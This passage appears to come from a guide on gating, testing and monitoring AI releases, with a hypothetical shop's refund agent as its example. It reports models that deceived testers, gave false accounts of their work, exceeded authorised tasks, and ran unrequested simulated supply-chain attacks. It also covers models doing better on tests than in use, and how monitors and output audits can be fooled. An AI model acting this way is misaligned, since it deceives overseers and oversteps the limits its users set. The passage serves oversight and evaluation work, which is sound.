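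Every condition has to hold, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another, as it can in an overall score. In his experiment, Eslamimehr also gave each model a weighted score, in which safety on harmful requests counted for 45 percent and helpfulness, safe alternatives and not refusing harmless requests made up the rest. GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 and GPT-5 mini 0.87, although GPT-5.5 complied slightly more with harmful requests (0.033 against 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1). That difference may be chance, since it comes from 35 and 44 graded replies. But even if it were real, GPT-5.5 would rank higher under a gate that used only the weighted score.

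Eslamimehr checked an eight-state model of the release process and found that no version could go live without meeting every condition. But the signing, access and rollback services exist only as specifications, so nobody has tested the design on real releases. People still decide whether a finding blocks a release or is an accepted risk, and that choice can matter more than any of the formulas.

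More signatures do not always mean more protection. Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the chances that each of three reviewers misses a serious fault, and let γ be the chance of a common problem that may mislead all of them. Eslamimehr's bound for automatic detectors applies to reviewers as well:

P(all three miss the fault) ≤ γ + (1 − γ)ε₁ε₂ε₃.

If three reviewers sign off on a release, each misses one fault in five, and they work independently, all three will miss a given fault 0.8 percent of the time. If they all rely on a summary that omits the fault 5 percent of the time, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 5.8 percent, and adding a fourth reviewer hardly helps. At least one reviewer should therefore read some of the conversations instead of the summary.

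### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two respects.

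The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. These improvements may be connected to the faults, since an agent that persists through obstacles may also push past limits it should respect. Jain described the balance as difficult.

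OpenAI launched GPT-4o when the measurements were good and only some testers had doubts, but did not launch GPT-6.1 Astra when the measurements themselves were bad. The second decision suggests that behaviour can now block a release, as the company promised in 2025. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold a model because of testers' impressions when the measurements are good, which was the harder part of the promise. Holding GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier because OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models only days earlier.

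OpenAI has not published the limit that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the company set it beforehand. Jain's account is mostly a comparison with the previous model. A study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some reason to trust such comparisons more than absolute rates. Models that reasoned a lot about what a test was meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so the test rates were misleading. But models with better test results still tended to do better in use.

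According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will look for the root cause and train the same base model further, rewarding the right behaviour. The system cards (public test reports) for the later GPT-6.2 models cover both faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Among other things, the tests check whether a model conceals obstacles from users or exceeds its permissions. A fixed test can catch the return of a known fault, but a model trained against that fault may do better on the test than elsewhere. Passing new cases that the training team has not seen would be better evidence of a repair.

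### Fixed rules and judgment in OpenAI's policies

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the Critical level if it could create new ones.

| Rule | Fixed condition | Left to judgment |
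|---|---|---|
| High capability | No deployment without sufficient safeguards | Whether the model has reached the level, and which safeguards are sufficient |
| Critical capability | Sufficient safeguards during development as well | The same two questions |
| Stage reviews, November 2026 | A safety review before a model moves to the next stage | What evidence is enough |
| Control Room, November 2026 | An approved safety case for every task in which a model acts as an agent | Whether the case is convincing |

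At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group may recommend deployment, further tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. An objection from the group therefore does not stop a release by itself, whereas a missing signature would under SAGE.

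A model with a Critical rating can still be released. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model with that rating. The company said the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. Restricting access to vetted customers is one of the safeguards, and whether it reduces the risk enough is a matter of judgment.

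The framework's thresholds could not have stopped either the sycophantic GPT-4o or GPT-6.1 Astra, because flattery and false reports about completed work fall outside its three tracked areas. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, which hardly describes flattery. OpenAI published this version nine days before it began to roll out the GPT-4o update. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI Act and may define catastrophic risk differently, so one candidate can face two standards.

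The stage reviews of November 2026 cover damage a model can do before any customer uses it. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Once a model is in internal use, employees can give it access to the wider internet, their Slack messages, code and internal systems. Containment then protects much less, so the company relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, especially for leaks of sensitive data and attempts to get around restrictions. The last stage, external use, adds misuse by customers. Evidence that was enough for one stage may therefore not be enough for the next, even though the weights have not changed.

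The Insider describes a rule for agent tasks in Control Room that shows how fixed rules and judgment can work together. Software can reliably check that a task has an approved safety case, but people have to judge whether the case deserves approval. If they approve a bad case, the software will enforce that approval just as strictly.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Developers test a model with its safeguards removed to learn what it could do if the safeguards failed, and then test the released configuration to learn what the safeguards let through. Preventing a particular harm depends almost entirely on the safeguards if the model can cause that harm without them, and depends little on them if it can't.

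The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published such a result for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The tests involved simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Astra was more likely than two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, to carry out these attacks without authorisation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol.

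Testing only the released configuration could hide most of this difference. If a safeguard stopped 95 percent of the attacks by either model, Astra would succeed in about 1.5 percent of runs and Sol in 0.3 percent, and a test of 100 runs might well record no successes for either. To bring Astra down to Sol's rate, the safeguard would have to stop about 98.9 percent. A developer can therefore use the test without safeguards to work out how effective the safeguards have to be.

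The 29.2 percent does not measure how often the released Astra attacks anyone. AISI stressed that its tests were simulations, and it ran them with the safeguards off, so they cannot replace a test of the released version.

Removing a model's internal safeguards creates a danger of its own, as the Hugging Face incident showed, so a developer that does this needs stronger barriers around the model.

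The shop can apply the method to its $150 rule. Engineers remove the approval check from the refund tool in a copy of the system that uses no real money, then count how often the agent tries to pay. Suppose the new version tries in one run out of five, and the old one did so in one out of 1,000. The approval check in the live system would still block both, but the new version would do much more damage if the check ever failed, so the shop may hold the release.

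### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It tries to show why the test results are sufficient, which a table of results does not do. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries later adopted them.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a common form with three elements. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The shop's main claim might be "the agent will very rarely disclose one customer's data to another". Its case could run as follows:

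- The account tool opens only the record of the customer who has logged in. Evidence: the code and its tests.
- The model discloses memorised data in at most 1 percent of attacks. Evidence: 299 attacks without a disclosure.
- Real attacks are rare and resemble the ones in the test. Evidence: a sample of last year's customer messages.
- The data has no other way to reach a customer. Evidence: a list of everything the agent can read.

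The first two points come directly from the pipeline, but the last two are weaker because attackers may change their methods and the list may be incomplete. The 299 attacks would not support the main claim without those last two points, and nobody would notice if a plain table of results left them out.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The ideal is a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", though the company doubts it can make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to the blogger thezvi, the proposed steps include having staff imagine how a run might go wrong and record their dissent before it starts, and requiring the research lead, the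 head of safety and the chief scientist to all approve the run. He would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that approval does not rest with a single level of management. He also worries about the reliance on lists of known risks, and doubts that even the full programme would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists from older safety-critical fields, make the more basic complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" and left out much of the method. They note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Engineers normally begin a safety case when design begins and maintain it until the system is retired, whereas work on frontier AI has mostly tried to justify deployment after the model is finished. An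 aircraft engine is safe because of its designers' decisions, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. Engineers in those fields would not accept that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong.

They also find faults in individual safety cases. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They also object to a proposal to turn safety cases into fixed standards, because safety cases are meant to be adapted to each system and change with it.

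Other researchers reject safety cases more broadly. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt thinks safety cases worsen developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers may stop testing once they have produced one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence throughout development and keep the case open after release. They concede that a badly made one becomes "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

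Lee and colleagues argue that the older method may not transfer so easily to AI because engineers design an aircraft to a precise specification, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Updates by outside suppliers and the lack of settled right answers add to the difficulty. AI developers therefore have to rely more on testing the trained model than aircraft engineers do on testing the built aircraft.

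Both points seem right, and GPT-4o illustrates them. Nobody could have calculated the model's sycophancy from its design. But adding thumbs-up ratings to the training reward was a design decision with a foreseeable risk, and a safety case begun at that point would have listed flattery as a hazard and required a test for it. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training partly answers the criticism, and the four claims that Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI go further. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one claim is that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, and another is that models' reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

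### Automatic gates and expert judgment

An automatic gate applies the same rule to every candidate, even when a launch is close, and is easy to audit. But it can only catch faults that someone has written a check for. In April 2025, even a perfectly reliable gate would have released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because no blocking check covered sycophancy.

People can notice faults that nobody listed, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. But people are also inconsistent, get tired, and may be reluctant to delay colleagues' work. The testers' judgment was better than the metrics, but the judgment of the people who made the final decision was worse. Replacing the gate with experts would not have settled which experts to believe.

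Requiring both the gate and the reviewers to approve a release is safer. Suppose the gate misses 20 percent of bad candidates and the reviewers miss 40 percent. If their misses are independent, only 8 percent of bad candidates get past both. But requiring both also delays more good candidates. If each wrongly holds 10 percent of them, also independently, together they hold 19 percent. The delay is usually worth it for an agent that moves money or can attack other computers. It isn't worth it for a change to the colour of a button, so the shop can limit human review to changes that affect what the agent does.

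Only releasing a version or loosening a restriction should require both a pass at the gate and a reviewer's approval. Either the gate or a reviewer should be able to stop a candidate alone. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o after deciding to do so, and also requiring a committee to approve the return to a known version would have left the faulty one in use for longer.

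## Checking the running system after release

The gate releases a set of files with known digests. Customers use a service that runs those files, and that service can behave differently from the tested system even with identical weights. The service can also change after release, when a supplier replaces the model or an employee edits the prompt. The shop therefore has to keep testing the refund agent for as long as customers use it.

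### Same weights, different behaviour

A provider can quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, which slightly changes its calculations. Serving software assembles each conversation into the text the model reads and converts the model's output into replies and tool calls. Large services spread requests over many servers, which may have different settings. A provider may also add a hidden prompt, handle tool calls in its own way, or cut off long conversations and replies.

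vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much the serving software can matter. vLLM is an open-source program for running language models. An engineer used it to run Kimi K2, a model whose weights the company Moonshot AI has published, on about 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 valid tool calls on this test, but the copy on vLLM made only 218. The main cause was a missing marker that opens the model's turn. Without it, the model often continued the user's text instead of answering.

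Repairs raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not included in the current request. Moonshot's service has an extra component that blocks such calls, but vLLM lacked one. If the refund agent depended on a safeguard like this, moving it to another provider would remove the safeguard even if the model's weights stayed the same.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched an index that compares providers serving the same open model. The company runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference and expresses each provider's score as a percentage of the reference score. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the company uses 500 tool-use tasks, 250 hard questions and 25 questions about long documents, and repeats each set three or ten times to measure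 random variation.

Some providers of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent on tool use, while the reference scored 37 percent. The GLM-5.2 providers with the tightest limits on reply length scored at most half as high as the reference on the hard questions, because their replies were cut off before the model finished reasoning. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

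The overall index averages the three tests, which can hide a fault that matters to a particular user. A provider that scored 22 percent instead of 37 percent on tool use but agreed perfectly on the other two tests would have an index of about 86 percent. The shop should look at the tool-use score, since its agent has to call the refund tool correctly.

How technical errors are counted also affects the comparison. If Artificial Analysis has several runs from the same day, it uses the one with the fewest errors. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. On this stricter count, the model GLM-4.6 scored from about 80 percent to below 40 percent across 15 providers, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Although the stricter count is a poor measure of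 the model, it measures the service well because customers encounter these errors too.

Model makers have an interest in these comparisons, because users blame the model for a provider's mistakes. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a public tool for checking providers of its Kimi models. The tool first confirms that a provider enforces the required settings, since wrong settings had caused many of the complaints Moonshot investigated. It then runs benchmarks, including mathematics problems with very long answers, which reveal faults that don't show up in short answers. A full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so a daily check needs to be much smaller.

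### Three serving faults at Anthropic

A developer that serves its own model can have the same problem. In August and early September 2025, some users got worse answers than usual from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the serving system.

The first of three faults began on August 5 and initially sent 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. A routine change in traffic distribution on August 29 made the problem worse, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. The second fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third arose when new code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden compiler bug, which sometimes made the servers drop the most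 likely word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the bug until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks, and released new versions first to small "canary" groups. It gives several reasons why these checks were not enough. The benchmark scores were noisy, and they did not reflect what users were experiencing because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

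The first fault was hard to detect largely because it affected so few requests. It misrouted 0.8 percent of them, so even if every misrouted request had led to a wrong answer, a benchmark score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points. Epoch AI found differences of up to six points between settings on a test of 198 questions, and even those were not statistically significant.

Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. A tester who sends every message in one session is therefore likely to find either no misrouted requests or many. The shop should open a new session for each test conversation and spread the sessions over the day.

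The first fault lasted a month before Anthropic deployed a fix, which took up to two more weeks to reach every platform. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said that it would run quality tests continuously on the live system. The shop can try out such a test by running it on a copy of the agent with a deliberately wrong setting.

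### Comparing two sets of outputs

Testing whether two services produce the same distribution of answers is more sensitive than benchmarking, which checks only whether the answers are right. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this test to 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models, all now old, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Some differed from the original more than a different language model would have.

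The method takes a sample of replies from each service, using the same prompts, and counts how many positions in two replies contain the same token (a word or part of a word). Let S_AA be the average number of matches between two replies from service A, S_BB the average for two replies from B, and S_AB the average for one reply from each. The distance between the services is

S_AA + S_BB − 2·S_AB.

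Suppose two replies from the same service match in 20 positions on average, but replies from different services match in 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If both services ran the same model in the same way, the distance would be close to zero.

To find out whether a distance of 12 is more than chance would produce, the tester mixes the replies to each prompt, divides them at random into two new groups and calculates the distance again. After 1,000 shuffles, the tester counts how many gave a distance of at least 12. If fewer than 50 did, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level.

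With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt from each service, the test detected quantization and other deliberate changes in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. It was much less likely to detect a mild form of quantization that halves the number of digits. Gao and colleagues also briefly trained a model on 1,000 programming examples. In more than half of the trials, the test then detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. An update meant to improve a supplier's coding model could likewise affect how the refund agent writes to customers.

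In August 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, compared six outside providers of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's official service. They chose 12 text openings and had each provider continue every opening by one token, 50 times. The official service also reports the probability of each likely next token, so they could compare a provider's counts with the official probabilities. Their measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the official service produces token i with probability pᵢ and the provider does so with probability qᵢ, the divergence is

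Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. If the official service answers "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent, and a provider answers "yes" 90 percent and "no" 10 percent, the divergence is about 0.12. All six providers differed significantly from the official service, with values from 0.12 to 0.57. The value was about zero when the official service was compared with itself.

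An average can miss intermittent faults, so Wu and colleagues also had each service write 20 passages of 500 tokens and measured how far each passage departed from the official model's predictions. StreamLake had the smallest typical departure of any service but the second-largest extreme departure. A team that ran only one short test might have picked it as the most faithful provider.

### What a difference can prove

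Detecting a difference does not show what caused it. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public services for a small Llama model and found large variation, but notes that a high score can result from a harmless choice, such as a different template for marking who is speaking. Wu and colleagues likewise say their test can't show which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. They also found little connection between their measures and accuracy on a set of hard science questions.

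With enough replies, a tester can detect differences too small to matter, and a supplier's new model may differ from the old one because it is better. If a comparison of outputs finds a difference, the tester should therefore repeat the release tests to check whether the agent still meets its limits. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that the model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the method of Gao and colleagues on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify faithful service, since the test covers only the replies it examined.

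A dishonest provider can also recognise test messages, send those to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Wu and colleagues concede that no test based on outputs can defeat a provider that recognises every test message. Test messages that look like ordinary requests are harder to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that is harder to spot because it works on natural questions and sends each one only once. Some cryptographic methods offer firmer guarantees. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one in which the provider commits to a kind of digest of the model's internal calculations, which lets a checker later detect a change of model, prompt or number format. But the provider has to take part, and a small customer can seldom demand that.

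The shop needs a stricter threshold for a daily comparison than for a single one. At the 5 percent level, an unchanged model would cause about 18 false alarms a year. At 0.1 percent, it would cause one about every three years, but the shop would need more replies to detect the same change. An e-process, the running bet used in release tests, would also let the shop check the results every day without accumulating false alarms.

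### When to test again

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, argue that a test run once before release is not enough, partly because a supplier can update a model without telling anyone. In their scheme, every change to the code, model or prompt starts a new evaluation, and tests also run continuously between changes. For the refund agent, the events might be these:

| Event | How the shop finds out | What it does |
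|---|---|---|
| New weights or a supplier update | New version name, or a difference in the daily comparison | Reruns all behaviour tests |
| Edited prompt | New digest | Reruns all behaviour tests |
| Changed tool | New digest | Reruns the tool's own tests and all behaviour tests |
| New provider or serving settings | Notice from the provider, or the daily comparison | Checks the settings, then reruns all behaviour tests |
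| Drift in use | Customers ask for different things than before | Writes new test cases, then reruns the tests |
| Incident | Complaint or monitor | Stops the rollout, investigates and adds a test |
| Expired evidence | Date in the evidence record | Reruns the expired check |

Drift is the easiest of these to overlook because no file changes. Suppose the agent decides 98 percent of simple refund claims correctly but only 80 percent of claims about damaged goods. When damaged goods make up 5 percent of claims, it decides 97.1 percent of all claims correctly. If the shop starts selling furniture and their share rises to 30 percent, accuracy falls to 92.6 percent even though the agent hasn't changed. Google's *Production ML systems*, a guide for engineers, advises updating the test data when it no longer resembles live data, while keeping the same quality threshold. Without a fixed threshold,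 a developer could accept the lower score as normal.

### xAI's unauthorised prompt change

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this person had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

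The statement mentions no change to the weights, and a gate that guarded only the weights would not have stopped this change. A prompt needs at least as much protection as the weights, since one person can rewrite it in a minute, while retraining a model takes far longer and usually involves more people. Requiring a review is not enough if employees can still edit the live prompt directly. Only the gate should have permission to write to the server, and the server should refuse to load a prompt whose digest has no valid approval. The shop can test this by having an engineer try to add a harmless sentence to the prompt without approval.

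xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. This was not the first such case. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February, Grok had briefly censored sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump, and that an xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee's unapproved prompt change.

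Grok failed again in July, when it posted replies with Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that this time xAI blamed an update to an "upstream code path" and later removed outdated code. Outsiders can read a published prompt, but they can't tell whether it is everything the model receives. The gate therefore also has to cover the code that assembles the prompt. xAI's explanations are also hard to verify. VentureBeat notes that in May the company did not say who had made the change or how it got past the approval process.

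### When the refund agent's supplier updates the model

Suppose the refund agent's supplier replaces the model on a Monday night but keeps its name. Every morning, the shop sends the agent 25 fixed messages, ten times each, and compares the replies with a sample saved from the release tests. On Tuesday, the replies differ from the saved sample by far more than chance would explain. A second sample confirms the difference, and the supplier admits to an update. The supplier still offers the old model under a dated name, so the shop switches back and treats the new model as a candidate for release. If the old model were gone, the shop could withdraw the agent's access to the refund tool, have staff decide the claims, and restore access once the new model had passed the release tests.

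The new version has to pass every behaviour test, including the 299 attacks that test for disclosures and the comparison with the old version on valid claims. The shop can reuse its record of the refund tool's $150 check because that check doesn't depend on the model. Engineers also run the new version on a copy of the live server. Google recommends this because a new model may need different software from the server's.

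After the candidate passes, the shop, which has 10,000 conversations a day, begins a staged rollout. It gives the new version to 1 percent of customers for a week, then to 10 percent, then to half, then to everyone. It assigns customers to versions at random and keeps each customer on the same version, so that nobody gets a different agent halfway through a dispute. It compares the two groups on the same days because a holiday season or a faulty batch of shoes can change the share of refunds under either version.

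The new version has a fault that no test covers. In 2 percent of conversations it promises that the money will arrive within 24 hours, but banks take up to five days. During the first stage this happens about twice a day. Customers complain only after the money fails to arrive, so a stage of a few hours would have ended before the first complaint. By the end of the week, 14 customers have received the false promise, compared with about 1,400 if the shop had released the version to everyone. A stage should therefore last longer than harms typically take to become visible.

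A small stage is unlikely to reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000 has about a 7 percent chance of occurring at least once in the first week's 700 conversations, and about a 50 percent chance in a week with 10 percent of customers. A small stage also can't reveal a fault that users like, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update, unless the shop measures something other than customer ratings.

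### Live monitors

Some monitors can check every action exactly. A script searches the payment log for a refund above the price, a second refund on the same order, or a payment above $100 without an approval. Finding even one is reason to stop payments automatically, because it means that the code meant to prevent it has failed.

Monitors that check the model's language are less reliable. Suppose a grader reads all 10,000 daily conversations, of which ten contain a real violation. If it catches 80 percent of violations and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other conversations, it produces about 108 alerts a day, of which only eight are real. Stopping the agent on every alert would keep it out of service, but an employee can review the 108 flagged conversations instead. The shop can also track the number of alerts. If it rises from about 108 to 200 a day, something has probably changed,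 even if the grader is often wrong about single conversations.

Simple counts are useful as well, such as the share of claims granted, the number of failed tool calls, the length of replies and the number of replies with characters from an unexpected alphabet. They require little computing and don't depend on another model's judgment. Someone has to keep a list of recent changes alongside the counts, including changes to the servers and to the distribution of traffic, so that people can connect a sudden rise to the change that probably caused it. Anthropic lacked a clear way to make that connection in August 2025.

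Complaints remain necessary. Anthropic found that user reports of specific changes helped isolate faults its tests had missed. A developer could ask a customer who reports a bad reply for permission to have an engineer read the conversation, which would avoid part of the privacy problem.

### Rollback and permanent tests

When the complaints about late refunds arrive, the shop returns the 1 percent to the old version. This is quick only if the old version is still ready to run, and it also has to work with everything that has changed since. If engineers have renamed a field in the refund tool during the week, the old version may no longer be able to issue refunds. Rehearsals of this switch should use the current tools and records, and the shop should repeat them after large changes.

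Rollback stops further harm but does not undo what has happened. The shop can use its logs to find the 14 customers and write to them. It can ask for a mistaken payment back, but it cannot retract a disclosed address.

Engineers then turn the requests that led to the false promise into a test. They first run it on the faulty version, because a test that passes there would not have caught the problem. If a fault appears in 2 percent of conversations, they need 149 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. They also write a broader test that checks every date, discount or callback the agent promises against the shop's policy. Without it, a later version could pass the first test and still promise a discount that doesn't exist.

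Some faults are hard to reproduce. Anthropic reports that the effects of its compiler fault depended on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. A permanent test for such a fault has to recreate the conditions of a busy server, and may still miss the fault.

The team should also record why each workaround exists and add a test that fails if someone removes it too soon. Anthropic's removal of its December workaround shows why, although a test for the original symptom might not have revealed the deeper fault in the compiler.

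### Changes approved in advance

If a manager has to review every supplier update from the beginning, the agent may run on an outdated model for weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for a similar problem with medical devices. The maker of an authorised device usually has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make changes that follow the plan without a new application.

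The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, first issued in final form in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- An assessment of their benefits and risks, including how several modifications might interact.

Suppose a program marks possible strokes on brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it on images from additional brands of scanner. The protocol states which data the maker will use, how it will keep the test images separate, and the minimum share of strokes the new version must find. The maker can introduce the new version if it meets every criterion; otherwise, the old version stays in use. Marking tumours as well would change what the program is for, and would normally require a new application.

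The shop can write a similar plan for its agent. It might allow a supplier's minor updates without a manager's review if the prompt and tools stay the same, all the tests pass and the rollout follows the usual stages. A new tool, a higher refund limit or a failed test would require a full review. Under the plan, the shop should also compare each update with the version the manager last approved, so that many small losses can't add up unnoticed.

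For general models, the procedure is best suited to changes with a narrow purpose, such as a new number format, a repair to the serving software or a stricter safeguard. A developer can say in advance what should stay the same after such a change and test for it. Retraining is harder to plan for. The stroke program has one use and a few measures of success, but people use a general model for tasks its developer never considered, and training on one subject can change its behaviour on others, as Gao and colleagues found with programming examples. A developer who planned to improve coding and tested only coding would not learn whether the model had also become better at breaking into computers.

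A developer could limit the plan by counting updates as approved in advance only while the model's measured abilities in dangerous areas stay below those of the version that went through the full review. This depends on tests that can find such abilities, and nobody has a complete list of the areas to test. The FDA can refuse a plan or act against a company that departs from it, but a developer that approves its own plan can rewrite it before the next launch.

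### Does monitoring excuse early release?

Continuous testing makes it easy for developers to justify releasing an unfinished system, since they can watch for faults and repair them later. Badagi and colleagues describe testing as risk reduction rather than proof of correctness, and a company in a hurry could take this to mean that no particular amount of testing is required before release. Customers then become the testers, usually without knowing it, and suffer the consequences of the faults they find. The promised monitoring may also fail. Anthropic needed a month to correct its first fault, and xAI's round-the-clock team did not prevent the trouble with Grok in July.

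Defenders of continuous testing can answer that some faults appear only in use. To show before release that a fault occurs in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 test conversations without the fault. With 10,000 real conversations a day, a fault at that rate would occur about once every ten days. Waiting longer before release would not have shown the shop how customers would behave once it began selling furniture. Badagi and colleagues also want developers to set limits beyond which a system should not be deployed, so their approach still includes a gate.

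The reply justifies monitoring in addition to the release tests, but not in place of any of them. The shop can set its release limits as if there would be no monitoring, and use the results from live use only to restrict or withdraw a version. It can accept more uncertainty about faults whose harm it can repair. If the first stage has 100 conversations a day, a fault affects 1 percent of them, and the shop takes two days to notice it and roll back, the fault will harm about two customers. That may be acceptable if the harm is a wrong delivery date. But the shop can't undo the disclosure of someone's address to a violent former partner, so a small first stage and a quick rollback don't justify relaxing the test for it.

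## What laws and outside assessors require

So far the shop has set its own limits, run its own tests and decided on its own releases. Laws and outside assessors can take some of these decisions out of a developer's hands, but they ask for different things. A company that advertises an "independent assessment" may mean any of the following:

- A product test checks whether one version meets stated requirements. The 299 attacks on the refund agent are a product test.
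- An audit of procedures checks whether a company does what its own rules or the law require. An auditor might pick 20 of the shop's releases from last year and ask for the evidence records behind each one.
- A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how often it breaks into a simulated network, without passing or failing it.

The shop could pass an audit with a bad agent if its rules allowed disclosures in 20 percent of attacks and it followed those rules. It could also fail because it had lost its records, even if the agent was good. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence for claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. That definition covers tests of a model and its safeguards, but not checks on whether the company follows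 its own rules.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. The refund agent is very unlikely to be one, so the shop's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If the shop used the same model to rank job applicants, that system would normally be high-risk, because employment is one of the eight areas listed in Annex III.

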